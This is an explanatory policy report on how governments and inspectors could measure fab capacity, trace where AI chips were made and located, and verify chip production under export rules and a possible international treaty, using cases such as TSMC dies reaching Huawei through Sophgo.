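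Estimates of Huawei's AI accelerators show how easily analysts can confuse sales with production. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the US export controls chief, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates later in 2025 were as high as about 800,000. One reason for the gap is that Huawei also had dies from TSMC. The think tank CSIS reported in March that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's accelerators, ordered through other companies, before the supply was cut off. At two dies each, those would be enough for a million accelerators. An analyst who estimated SMIC's wafer output from Huawei's sales would therefore credit SMIC with dies that came from Taiwan. No public count yet shows how many of the 2025 accelerators contained TSMC dies.

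Fabs can also be missing from the data. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was building a network of fabs under other companies' names. The OECD cites that report as an example of new Chinese investments that commercial databases added only after the press reported them. This is one reason the OECD thinks its figures for China are too low.

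### What governments already check

The United States checks individual fabs because it subsidises them. The Commerce Department sets separate milestones for each project, covering construction, machine installation and minimum production levels. It pays only after the company proves that it has met a milestone. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes three dates. A company can miss the anticipated date without penalty, but it loses the payment if it misses the due date. If the whole project isn't finished by the clawback date, the government can demand its money back.

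By July 2025, companies had reported reaching 24 of 161 milestones, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). The department had certified one project as complete, a new leading-edge logic fab in Arizona. This was almost certainly TSMC's first fab there, since Intel's Fab 52 did not begin volume production until that October. By April 2026, companies had met every due date, though some were behind their anticipated dates. The department had by then paid out $13.1 billion, about 42% of the grants.

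These figures are a limited measure of capacity, because a company can meet a milestone by finishing a building and can renegotiate the dates. One firm delayed two projects by two years in return for adding another that it could open sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* lists other reasons for postponements, including doubts about federal funding, weak demand and a lack of skilled workers.

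A government can lose information about a fab's progress when it changes the terms of its funding, as the US did with Intel. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) included a schedule of milestones and a standard certificate for completed projects. When the government took its stake in Intel in August 2025, it removed the milestones that Intel had not yet met. According to GAO, Intel's six projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. An accountant can check that spending from invoices, but it doesn't measure how many wafers any of the fabs can process.

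The quality of the checking is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program* reports that GAO found no documented procedures for monitoring fraud risk over the life of the programme. Checks will have to continue until the last milestone is due in October 2033, but the Commerce Department receives no new money for these incentives after fiscal year 2026.

### Why the American rule on China counts floor space

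Under the 2023 limits on building in China, a subsidised company may not expand a fab there by more than 5% for ten years after an award, with exceptions for older kinds of chips. The rule measures capacity in wafer starts per year, and each company's agreement with the government records a starting figure. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month could add at most 1,000 a month.

The Commerce Department initially proposed counting new machines as expansion too. Chipmakers objected that they replace and improve machines all the time, which raises capacity a little even when they aren't planning to expand. The department agreed to count a capacity increase as expansion only if it comes from a new cleanroom, production line or other physical space. It reasoned that floor space stays the same from month to month, while wafer starts fluctuate, and that added space is "substantially easier to monitor".

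This makes the rule easy to enforce, but a company could fit faster machines into the same room and raise output by far more than 5% without breaking it. The original definition also focused on expanding existing fabs, and the department amended it in December 2023, according to the Federal Register. Much of the rule depends on companies' own reports. Each notice of a planned expansion must include the fab's current and planned node and capacity, and a chief executive or equivalent officer must certify it. The government can recover the entire grant if the company breaks the rule.

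### Conditions and statistics in other countries

European and Japanese subsidies come with conditions about supply as well as construction. When the European Commission approved Germany's €5 billion for the Dresden fab in 2024, it expected 480,000 wafers a year at full operation in 2029, which matches the planned 40,000 a month. The fab's operator must accept priority orders from the EU in a shortage and share unexpectedly high profits with Germany. Japan requires subsidised chipmakers to keep producing for at least ten years and to raise output when supplies are tight. Its economy ministry certifies each plan and has published a capacity of 55,000 wafers a month for TSMC's first Kumamoto fab.

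To enforce these promises, officials need to know both what a fab could make and what it is making. A fab that claims to be full during a shortage may have idle machines or have given its capacity to a customer that pays more. Officials can check such a claim only with production records, so the right to see them matters more than the capacity stated in the approval.

Official statistics rarely show what a single fab can produce. China's statistics bureau counted 451.4 billion chips made in 2024, but that total counts a power chip worth a few cents the same as an AI accelerator. The US Census Bureau asks factories every quarter for the value of what they made and what they could make at full capacity, but by law it keeps each factory's answers confidential and publishes only industry totals. Chipmakers used to pool their own figures on wafer capacity and utilisation through a programme called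 SICAS, but it ended after 2011.

The OECD is trying to fill part of the gap with common definitions. Its paper *Chips, nodes and wafers* sorts chips into logic, memory, analog and other, and classifies fabs by technology, product and capacity. The OECD's database also records each fab's status. A finished building counts as "under construction" until its owner has equipped it, which keeps unequipped buildings out of the total for working fabs. But a fab counts as "in production" from its first test wafers, when it may be years from full output. The database lists 1,326 of its 1,433 fabs as "in production".

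Common definitions make it easier to compare countries, but they don't make the numbers more accurate. The OECD concludes that current commercial data are not enough to answer key policy questions. It also puts trust ahead of detail in its principles for the database, because companies and data providers restrict what it may reveal about any one firm. An outsider can use the results to compare Taiwan with Japan, but not to check a particular fab in either.

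### Certifying the US–Taiwan quota

The January 2026 deal ties Taiwanese companies' duty-free chip imports to their American capacity, but the US Department of Commerce published no unit for measuring either. A Federal Register (2026) notice in May put some of the deal's tariff terms into effect. The notice covers car parts, wood products and some aircraft parts, according to Supply Chain Dive, so it doesn't settle the unit for chips. Focus Taiwan reports that Taiwan's chief negotiator said in May that the government would help companies negotiate their own quotas and the products covered. If each company gets a private formula, outsiders may never be able to check the result.

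The unit used to measure capacity could change an import quota a lot. Suppose a company finishes an American fab that can make 20,000 N4 wafers a month, worth $18,000 each, and wants to import N2 chips worth $30,000 a wafer. The quota for a finished fab is 1.5 times its capacity. A quota measured in wafers would let the company import the chips from 30,000 N2 wafers a month, while a quota measured by value would allow $540 million of chips a month, or 18,000 N2 wafers' worth.

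Customs officers also see chips, circuit boards and servers, not wafers. To apply a quota set in wafers, they would have to use the good-die formula to convert chips back into wafers. At 60 large dies per wafer, 30,000 wafers correspond to 1.08 million good dies if the yield is 60%, or 1.44 million if it is 80%. An importer would therefore gain by overstating its yield, while a company hiding chips from treaty inspectors would gain by understating it. If customs and the inspectors could compare the figures they receive, lying to either would be riskier.

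The Commerce Department already has most of what it needs to certify a quota. It could use the 2023 rule's measure of capacity, wafer starts per year, and require a separate figure for each class of node, signed by a senior officer. Auditors could compare these figures with the fab's machine list and production logs. During construction, the quota depends on planned capacity, which nobody can measure. Officials could compare the plan with the company's orders for machines, and collect the unpaid duty if the fab misses a deadline similar to the clawback date for grants.

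They would also have to decide whether a finished fab's capacity means what its machines could process or what it makes. Counting machines would let a company leave the fab half idle and still import its full quota. If they count output instead, a slump in demand would shrink the quota, and a company might run wafers it cannot sell to protect its imports. An audited average of the wafers sold to customers over several years would reduce both problems.

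## How can one tell where a particular chip was made?

A customs officer applying an import quota needs to know where each chip comes from, and the answer depends on whose rules apply. Suppose TSMC makes an accelerator's processor die in Phoenix and packages it in Taiwan, beside memory that SK Hynix made in South Korea. Another company then builds the package into a server in Mexico. Four countries contributed to the server, but customs law assigns it one country of origin.

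### One accelerator under three customs rules

US customs treats a product as coming from the country where it last went through a "substantial transformation", meaning that it became a new article with a different name, character or use. It has generally ruled that packaging a chip is such a transformation, so a chip's origin is usually the country where it was packaged.

China generally treats a product as originating in the last country where processing moved it from one tariff heading to another. Tariff headings are the four-digit codes that customs authorities use to classify goods. Bare dies and packaged chips share heading 8542, so packaging doesn't change a chip's origin. In April 2025, the China Semiconductor Industry Association told importers to declare the place of wafer fabrication as the origin, whether or not the chip was packaged.

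The European Union generally assigns a product's origin to the country where it last underwent substantial, economically justified processing. For integrated circuits, a 1989 regulation defined that processing as diffusion, the stage at which a fab forms circuits in the silicon. Diffusion still commonly counts as a basis for origin under EU trade agreements.

| Product at the border | United States | China | European Union |
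|---|---|---|---|
| Bare die from Phoenix | United States | United States | United States |
| Packaged accelerator from Taiwan | Taiwan | United States | Probably United States |
| Server from Mexico | Probably Mexico | Mexico | Probably Mexico |

None of the three gives South Korea as the origin, although the memory is a large part of an accelerator's cost. The European answers are the least certain. An importer could argue that CoWoS packaging is substantial enough to make the accelerator Taiwanese. If EU customs judged the work done in Mexico too simple to count, it could assign the server's origin to the country that supplied most of its materials by value.

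The choice of rule can be worth a lot of money. In April 2025, China's tariff on American goods reached 125%. It would have applied to a phone processor fabricated in Phoenix, even if the chip was packaged in Taiwan, but not to an identical one fabricated in Tainan. TSMC runs 5 nm-class processes, including N4, in both cities, so customs would need evidence that distinguishes two fabs running the same process to check an importer's claim.

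### Can anyone tell Phoenix from Tainan?

The costs below are rough estimates, since few laboratories publish their prices.

| Evidence | Separates two fabs running the same process? | Cost | Relies on the manufacturer's honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot and wafer records | Yes | Very little per chip; days or weeks for an audit | Yes, unless other firms' records agree |
| Markings | Only if they include a fab code or country | Nothing to a few hundred dollars | Yes |
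| Laboratory teardown | Not reliably | Tens of thousands of dollars for a full analysis | No |
| Electronic identifier | Yes, if the code can be linked to a fab | Almost nothing to read | Yes |
| Fingerprint of one chip | Only if someone recorded it at the fab | Seconds of test time | Only when it is first recorded |
| Statistical fingerprint of a fab | Possibly | Many chips of known origin, then a short test | Yes, if it supplies the known chips |

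Lot and wafer records are the most direct evidence of where a chip was made. A fab gives each batch a lot number and marks a code on every wafer with a laser. Its software logs the machines that processed the wafer, and testers map which dies work. If the packager also records where it put each die, an auditor can trace a finished accelerator back to one position on one wafer. A manufacturer could falsify its own log, but the false entries would have to match the packager's receipts and the airline's shipping documents.

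Some chip packages are printed with the countries where the chip was made. AMD has sold desktop processors marked "Diffused in USA", "Diffused in Taiwan" and "Made in China", because they contained dies made in the United States and Taiwan and were packaged in China. Counterfeiters can sand off this text and print something else. Markings on the die, such as a logo or design name, are much harder to change because the fab prints them along with the circuit. But two fabs using copies of the same masks will print the same markings.

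In a teardown, a laboratory dissolves the package and photographs the die. It then cuts thin cross-sections and measures the transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. The spacing of the transistors, the size of a memory cell and the choice of metals identify a company's process, if the laboratory has samples to compare. This works well for telling TSMC from SMIC but badly for telling TSMC's Phoenix fab from its Tainan fab, because TSMC tries to make the two sites' output identical, and chips from two machines in the same fab also differ slightly. The analysis destroys the chip, so a laboratory can examine only a few from a shipment.

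Electronic identifiers are numbers that a tester writes permanently into fuses on the die. They often encode the lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates, so anyone who can match the lot number to a fab can tell where the chip was made. Some accelerators also hold a secret key and a certificate signed by the manufacturer. A smuggler can't easily copy that identity to another chip, but the signature doesn't prove that the manufacturer recorded the correct fab.

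A fingerprint uses small random differences between chips. One common type of memory cell, for example, tends to settle at 0 or 1 when switched on, depending on tiny mismatches between its transistors. Suppose an inspector records 256 of these bits at the fab. A later reading of the same chip might differ in 5% to 10% of them, while another chip should differ in about half. If the inspector accepts anything below 25% as a match, the chance that a random other chip passes is less than one in a million billion. Real bits are not perfectly random, so the true chance is higher, but it can still be low enough for a registry of hundreds of millions of chips. The fingerprint doesn't show where the chip was made, so linking it to a fab requires the inspector's original record.

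Researchers have also looked for patterns shared by all the chips from one fab. In 2016, a team from the University of Texas at Dallas and Texas Instruments trained software on electrical measurements of a 65 nm radio chip made in two fabs, and the software could identify which fab a chip came from. This is the only method here that could distinguish chips from sister fabs without a record for each chip, but nobody has published a similar test at the leading edge. A fab's pattern also drifts as engineers adjust its machines, so the reference samples would need regular updates.

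Even a good classifier would leave many doubtful cases. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and 100 of 1,000 chips declared as Tainan-made were actually made in Phoenix. It would flag 95 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 that were made in Tainan, so about a third of the flagged chips would have been declared correctly. Customs could use it to choose which importers to audit, but would need records to impose a duty.

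### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

TSMC legally made Huawei's first Ascend 910 accelerators until American rules cut off the supply in September 2020. In October 2024, TechInsights found that TSMC had also made a main processor die in the newer Ascend 910B, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo, a Chinese chip design firm, had ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if the chips were its own products, then passed the dies to Huawei.

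That sum is consistent with the more than two million dies that CSIS reported. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. The 910B's die measures about 665 mm², so a wafer holds about 80 dies. With one defect per 10 cm², as in the earlier yield example, about 51% would work, which gives just over two million working dies.

The investigation needed both the laboratory teardown and TSMC's order records to link Sophgo's order to the Huawei product. The records correctly showed that TSMC had made the dies and that Sophgo had paid for them, but they didn't point to Huawei. The teardown found TSMC's process inside a Huawei product but couldn't identify the buyer. According to press reports, TSMC then found that the die matched one it had made for Sophgo, stopped supplying the firm and told the US government.

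It also came late, because a laboratory can examine a chip only after getting hold of one. By October 2024, Sophgo had already received dies for about a year. Comparing Sophgo's wafer orders with its sales would have been cheaper and might have worked sooner. An auditor would have found an enormous gap, since Sophgo had no visible accelerator business large enough to use two million big dies.

According to press reports, the United States ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Two months later, the United States put Sophgo on its export blacklist. The committee's letter, dated August 2026, describes a possible $1 billion penalty against TSMC and says the company has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

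### What foundries now have to check

The case also led to the foundry due diligence rule, which took effect on January 16, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) why foundries had struggled to check what customers told them. A contract may forbid the foundry from analysing a customer's design, and it is hard to tell from a design file how fast the finished chip will be. The customer can also order modest-looking dies and have another company combine them into a powerful package.

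The rule therefore starts from facts that manufacturers can check. If a logic chip uses a 16/14 nm process or anything newer, the foundry must presume that it is a restricted AI chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a government list of approved firms, or qualifies as an "authorised" designer. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple.
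- The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the transistor count.

Counting transistors in the finished package accounts for chips that combine several dies. An accelerator with 80 billion transistors could consist of four dies with 20 billion each, so every die would be under the limit even though the package would be far over it.

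Authorised designers must be based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, and cannot have a Chinese parent company. The foundry must complete a vetting form for each designer and report every quarter which restricted chips it sold them and how many. These reports could help a government check production against sales, but they leave out approved designers, which make most of the world's accelerators. The arrangement is also temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved its cut-off from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that, a firm keeps the status only if it has applied for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying.

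For much of 2026, lawyers could argue about whether the due diligence rule still fully applied. The rule relies on a worldwide licence requirement that first appeared in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, the government had announced that it would not enforce that measure. Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) treated the due diligence rule as still in effect. The House committee's chairman agreed that it should be in effect, but warned in August that foundries might read the law differently and asked the agency to settle the question.

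On November 19, 2026, the agency formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption and tightened it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that some designers that are neither approved nor authorised now have fewer options. A Korean trade report, 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026), says that designers can no longer rely on a transistor count by the foundry or a packaging company if they or their ultimate parent are based in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up a front in Southeast Asia and splitting an accelerator into smaller dies.

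The rule is in force, and would have made Sophgo's orders much harder to place. Its weakest point is that a front company in Taiwan or Europe could hide its Chinese owner and pass as an authorised designer until the foundry or the government finds out.

### Following a chip from one owner to the next

A chain of custody extends such checks beyond the foundry. Each company that handles a chip records its identifier, the date, the sender and the next recipient, and an auditor compares the records. For example, if a fab ships 100,000 dies and the packager reports 92,000 packaged, 5,000 scrapped and 1,000 in stock, 2,000 are missing.

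A packager can also hide good dies by reporting them as scrap, much as a fab can by understating its yield, so the auditor may need to read the rejects' identifiers. Digital signatures make it hard to alter an old entry undetected, but they don't stop a company from making a false one. Sophgo, for example, could have signed for every die it received and still lied about who would use them.

American defence contractors already face rules of this kind, which Congress called for in 2011 because of counterfeit parts. A contractor normally has to buy electronic parts from the original manufacturer or an authorised seller. If it buys elsewhere, it must have a process for tracing the parts back to the manufacturer, and if it can't trace them, it is responsible for inspecting and testing them.

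Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act will push many more suppliers to trace their chips. It bars federal agencies from buying products that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their affiliates, according to Crowell's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* (2026), and regulators can add more companies. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* explains that the ban applies to chips these firms designed, produced or provided, and that suppliers may have to redesign products to replace those chips.

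The ban thus depends on the company behind a chip, not its customs origin. If SMIC makes a die and a firm in Malaysia packages it, US customs would normally call the chip Malaysian, but a federal agency still couldn't buy it. Teardown suits this question well, since examiners only have to recognise SMIC's process. But a server can contain hundreds of cheap chips for jobs such as power control, and nobody will spend tens of thousands of dollars examining each one. Contractors will instead rely on statements from their suppliers, which the 2023 act lets them do without commissioning an independent audit.

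The ban takes effect on December 23, 2027, a date set by the act. Regulators proposed the detailed rules on February 17, 2026 and took comments until April 20, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

### Where a chip is now

The proposed US Chip Security Act deals only with a chip's location and wouldn't show where it was made. It would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that helps detect whether someone has diverted them to a prohibited destination, such as China.

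The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several possible mechanisms from which the Commerce Department would choose. Auditors could count the chips at the approved site, an American company that controls the chips could certify that none are missing, or the chips could respond to a signal from a trusted server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. That version also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

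The signal method relies on the speed of light. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip can be at most 1,000 km away, since the signal had to travel both ways. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A reply that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out Beijing, about 4,500 km away. The reply has to be signed with a key that never leaves the chip, because otherwise someone could leave a copy of the key in Singapore and ship the chip to China.

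*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia's H100 accelerators. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's staff telling him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Given the demonstration, the objection is more convincing as a warning about cost and reliability across millions of chips than as a claim that the method can't work.

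The bill is close to becoming law but has not passed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the vote-tracking site wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. That text includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

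A location check would show that an accelerator is in Singapore, but not whether its die was made in Phoenix or Tainan. An official could look up the accelerator's identifier in a manufacturing registry, but then the registry would provide the evidence of origin. The check also would not have caught the dies that went to Huawei. Huawei controlled the design of the dies Sophgo received, and it would have had no reason to make its own accelerators report to an American server.

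## How would inspectors check fabs under an international agreement?

Customs officers and export agencies mostly check companies that their own countries' laws can punish. An agreement between rivals such as the United States and China would also need evidence from factories on each other's territory. No international inspection regime for fabs exists, only proposals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains the fullest proposal. It adapts the methods of nuclear treaties to show that reliable checks are possible, but doesn't recommend the scheme as policy.

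### Seven checks on a declared fab

Baker imagines a treaty that requires each country to report the location and identity of its cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. A country could break it by understating a fab's output, hiding machines inside the fab, moving chips after declaring them, or building a secret fab.

| Check | False declaration it could expose |
|---|---|
| Lists of machines and chips, compared with suppliers' records | Fewer machines or materials than suppliers delivered |
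| Building compared with its plans | A production room missing from the plans |
| Count of machines | Extra machines in a declared room |
| Instruments on the production line | Fewer wafers than the machines really processed |
| Monitoring of the gates | Undeclared chips going out or machines coming in |
| Random inspection of chips | Declared chips that are missing or altered |
| Interviews and tips | Any of these, or a fab elsewhere |

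The lists aren't proof on their own, so inspectors would need to check them against other evidence. For example, they could compare a fab's list of scanners with ASML's service records. Baker would also monitor purchases of materials, such as blank wafers.

Operators of nuclear plants give inspectors the building's design, and the inspectors walk through the plant to confirm that it matches. Baker proposes doing the same in fabs to find secret rooms. A hidden production room would need filtered air, gas pipes and a lot of power, which are hard to disguise from inspectors who have the design.

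Inspectors would then look for machines that are not on the list. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the number of lithography machines or the floor area to set an upper limit on output. At the earlier estimates of 4,400 wafers a month per scanner and 29 working accelerator dies per wafer, one extra EUV scanner could add about 128,000 dies a month if the fab's other machines kept up.

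Instruments on the machines or their power supply would measure the production line's activity. Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers a month with 25 EUV exposures each. Counters on its scanners should show 250,000 exposures. If they show 300,000, the extra 50,000 could come from 2,000 undeclared wafers or from 2,000 test wafers, which would be a normal number. Inspectors would have to account for test wafers too.

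Monitoring the gates has a precedent in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Inspectors outside designated missile plants could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to carry such a missile. Chips are much easier to move. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, which would hold about 725 working accelerator dies, so guards at a fab would have to check bags and parcels as well as lorries.

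For random inspections, inspectors would pick serial numbers from the declared list and ask to see those chips. Baker suggests requiring storage sites to keep chips for a minimum period, so that an operator can't answer every request by saying that the chip has just left. Inspectors would often visit at short notice. Interviews and tips could support every other check, since employees may know that a record is false even when it looks perfect.

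A fab could also report the correct number of chips but label accelerators as something else. To detect this, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using foundries' knowledge of their customers' designs, backed by independent teardowns. Inspectors at the fab would have to recognise an accelerator from its die layout, because the high-bandwidth memory that makes a finished accelerator easy to identify is added later, during packaging.

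### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Suppose a register lists N chips and M of them are missing. One random check fails to find a missing chip with probability 1 − M/N, and n independent checks all fail with probability (1 − M/N)ⁿ. To find at least one missing chip with probability p, inspectors therefore need

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

If 10,000 chips are missing from a million, a 90% chance of finding one takes 230 checks.

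| Chips on the register | Missing | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 22 | 44 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 230 | 459 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Inspectors need to make more checks when the missing chips are a smaller share of the register, so a larger register means more work if the number of missing chips that would cause concern stays the same. Baker also multiplies the number of checks by how often inspectors must repeat them, so quarterly rounds of 230 checks would mean 920 a year.

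The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random and that the owner can't move chips to meet each request. It slightly overstates the number of checks needed because it allows for inspectors picking the same chip twice. It also doesn't account for chips that are missing for innocent reasons. If 0.5% of chips are away for repair or wrongly recorded, 230 checks will find about one of them on average, so a single missing chip is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating.

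A more serious assumption is that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If they spot only half of the fakes put in place of missing chips, they need 460 checks instead of 230. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only reads labels could miss such replicas no matter how many checks they make. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works, looking for tampered labels and checking the identity of the company's representatives.

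The formula also doesn't cover chips that were never on the register, so checks inside the fab are especially important. Random checks can help there if the fab has to keep its rejected dies. In the earlier example, a fab reports a yield of 60% when its true yield is 80%, so it claims 240,000 rejects a month but has only 120,000. If inspectors ask to see four of the claimed rejects, chosen at random by wafer number and position, they have a 94% chance of picking at least one that isn't there.

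Fab inspections would not cover chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million but might leave about a million unaccounted for.

### Could governments set this up within a year?

Inspectors would audit inventories, use cameras, interview employees and check that a fab has the capacity its owner claims. Scher and Thiergart rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible, meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that governments could design and set it up in less than a year. In giving this rating, they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic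 and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives fab inspections only a medium rating for readiness, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. It gives a high rating to two simpler tasks, spotting the construction of new fabs and confirming that a fab has shut down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection, including of fabs, as deployable now but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring.

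These ratings are compatible. Inspectors could walk through a fab next month if its owner let them in, but there is no public sign that anyone has tested an exposure counter that TSMC would allow on its scanners and that Beijing would trust.

A treaty would also have to oblige countries to accept the checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Article VI would track every new AI chip from the fab until its installation in a declared data centre, and it covers logic dies, HBM, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's Executive Council, initially made up of the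 United States and China, could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

Article VI leaves the inspection methods to an annex that hasn't been written yet, so Baker's scheme is much more detailed about what inspectors would do. The article is stricter about machines than about chips, because a country could join, build up its fabs and then withdraw. Any transfer of machines for making AI chips, even between members, would need the approval of the whole council. The United States and China could therefore each block shipments of lithography scanners to fabs in the other country.

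Koopmanschap and Barten don't list the MIRI draft among the proposals that include fab inspections, presumably because it leaves the methods open. They think chip tracking and controls on transfers and fabs are together technically sufficient to keep new AI chips under control today. If these measures failed, governments could halt production at the few plants involved. But their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Those problems are more likely to prevent an agreement than difficulty in counting wafers.

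### Could a country hide a whole fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab can't make frontier AI chips today, because a fab capable of it would be too large and complex to hide. Scher and Thiergart also think covertly building a chip supply chain would be very difficult, and that rules backed by whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt.

This argument is stronger on complexity than on size. A line that starts only 1,000 wafers a month could make about 350,000 accelerator dies a year, at 29 working dies per wafer. It would need one EUV scanner and perhaps a few thousand square metres of cleanroom, which could fit in an ordinary industrial building. But even the smallest line needs at least one of every type of machine, engineers who can run them all, and a supply of high-bandwidth memory.

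Several signs could reveal a secret fab:

- **Construction.** Satellites can spot a large new industrial building, but a small line inside an existing building might show no change from above.
- **Machine purchases.** This is the best sign while ASML is the only source of EUV scanners. Baker would monitor sales by the other suppliers of machines and materials too.
- **Power.** A large fab's demand stands out, but a small line might use only a few megawatts, which is normal for a factory.
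- **Staff.** Scher and Thiergart put the number of experts who could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication at hundreds to thousands. If dozens of process engineers left known employers and stopped appearing anywhere else, an intelligence agency might notice. Tracking them would also intrude on the lives of people who had done nothing wrong.
- **Money.** Large payments for machines and raw materials leave records, even when a buyer uses other companies' names.

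This protection could weaken. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI, so a smaller or simpler fab could make enough chips for it. They add that such a fab would still be easier to find than the data centre using its chips, so the search for data centres would fail first. They recommend tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

More countries may also learn to build EUV machines. If China's EUV prototype leads to working scanners, inspectors will no longer be able to rely on a foreign supplier's records. Scher and Thiergart also worry that highly capable AI could help someone develop new ways to make chips.

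China can already partly avoid the bottleneck, because the older type of scanner SMIC uses is far more common than EUV machines. An undeclared production line in a known building is a more realistic worry there than a secret building. Commercial databases were slow to list some new Chinese fabs, even though those fabs had made little effort to hide from satellites. The claim that nobody could hide a fab is therefore strongest for 3 nm and 2 nm chips in countries that import their machines.

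Inspectors who suspected a site would also need permission to enter it. Baker and the MIRI draft both rely on challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at short notice. Under Article III of the draft, the Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus. Read literally, this would let the United States or China block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. Even so, no member had requested one by 2025.

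### What nuclear inspections caught, and what they cost

Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest inspection system of each type used in nuclear arms control. This record is less reassuring because Baker also finds no case of a country trying to divert a significant amount of nuclear material from a site under full international safeguards. The inspections may have deterred cheating, or they may never have faced a serious attempt.

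Weaker inspection systems have failed, mainly at undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally concentrated on those that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite the agency's inspections. Governments then gave the agency wider powers, but it still depends heavily on outside help. It has investigated secret nuclear facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran, mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, where it had special powers after the country's defeat in the Gulf War.

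Inspectors would probably also depend on tips, and the best would come from American and Chinese intelligence agencies. Both governments would have reasons to protect their sources, and each might exaggerate its suspicions about the other.

Detection could also come too late. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Baker thinks the accusation still came before the missile gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage. But five years is a long time in chipmaking, because TSMC advances by about two process generations in roughly that time and AI chips are typically in use for only a few years.

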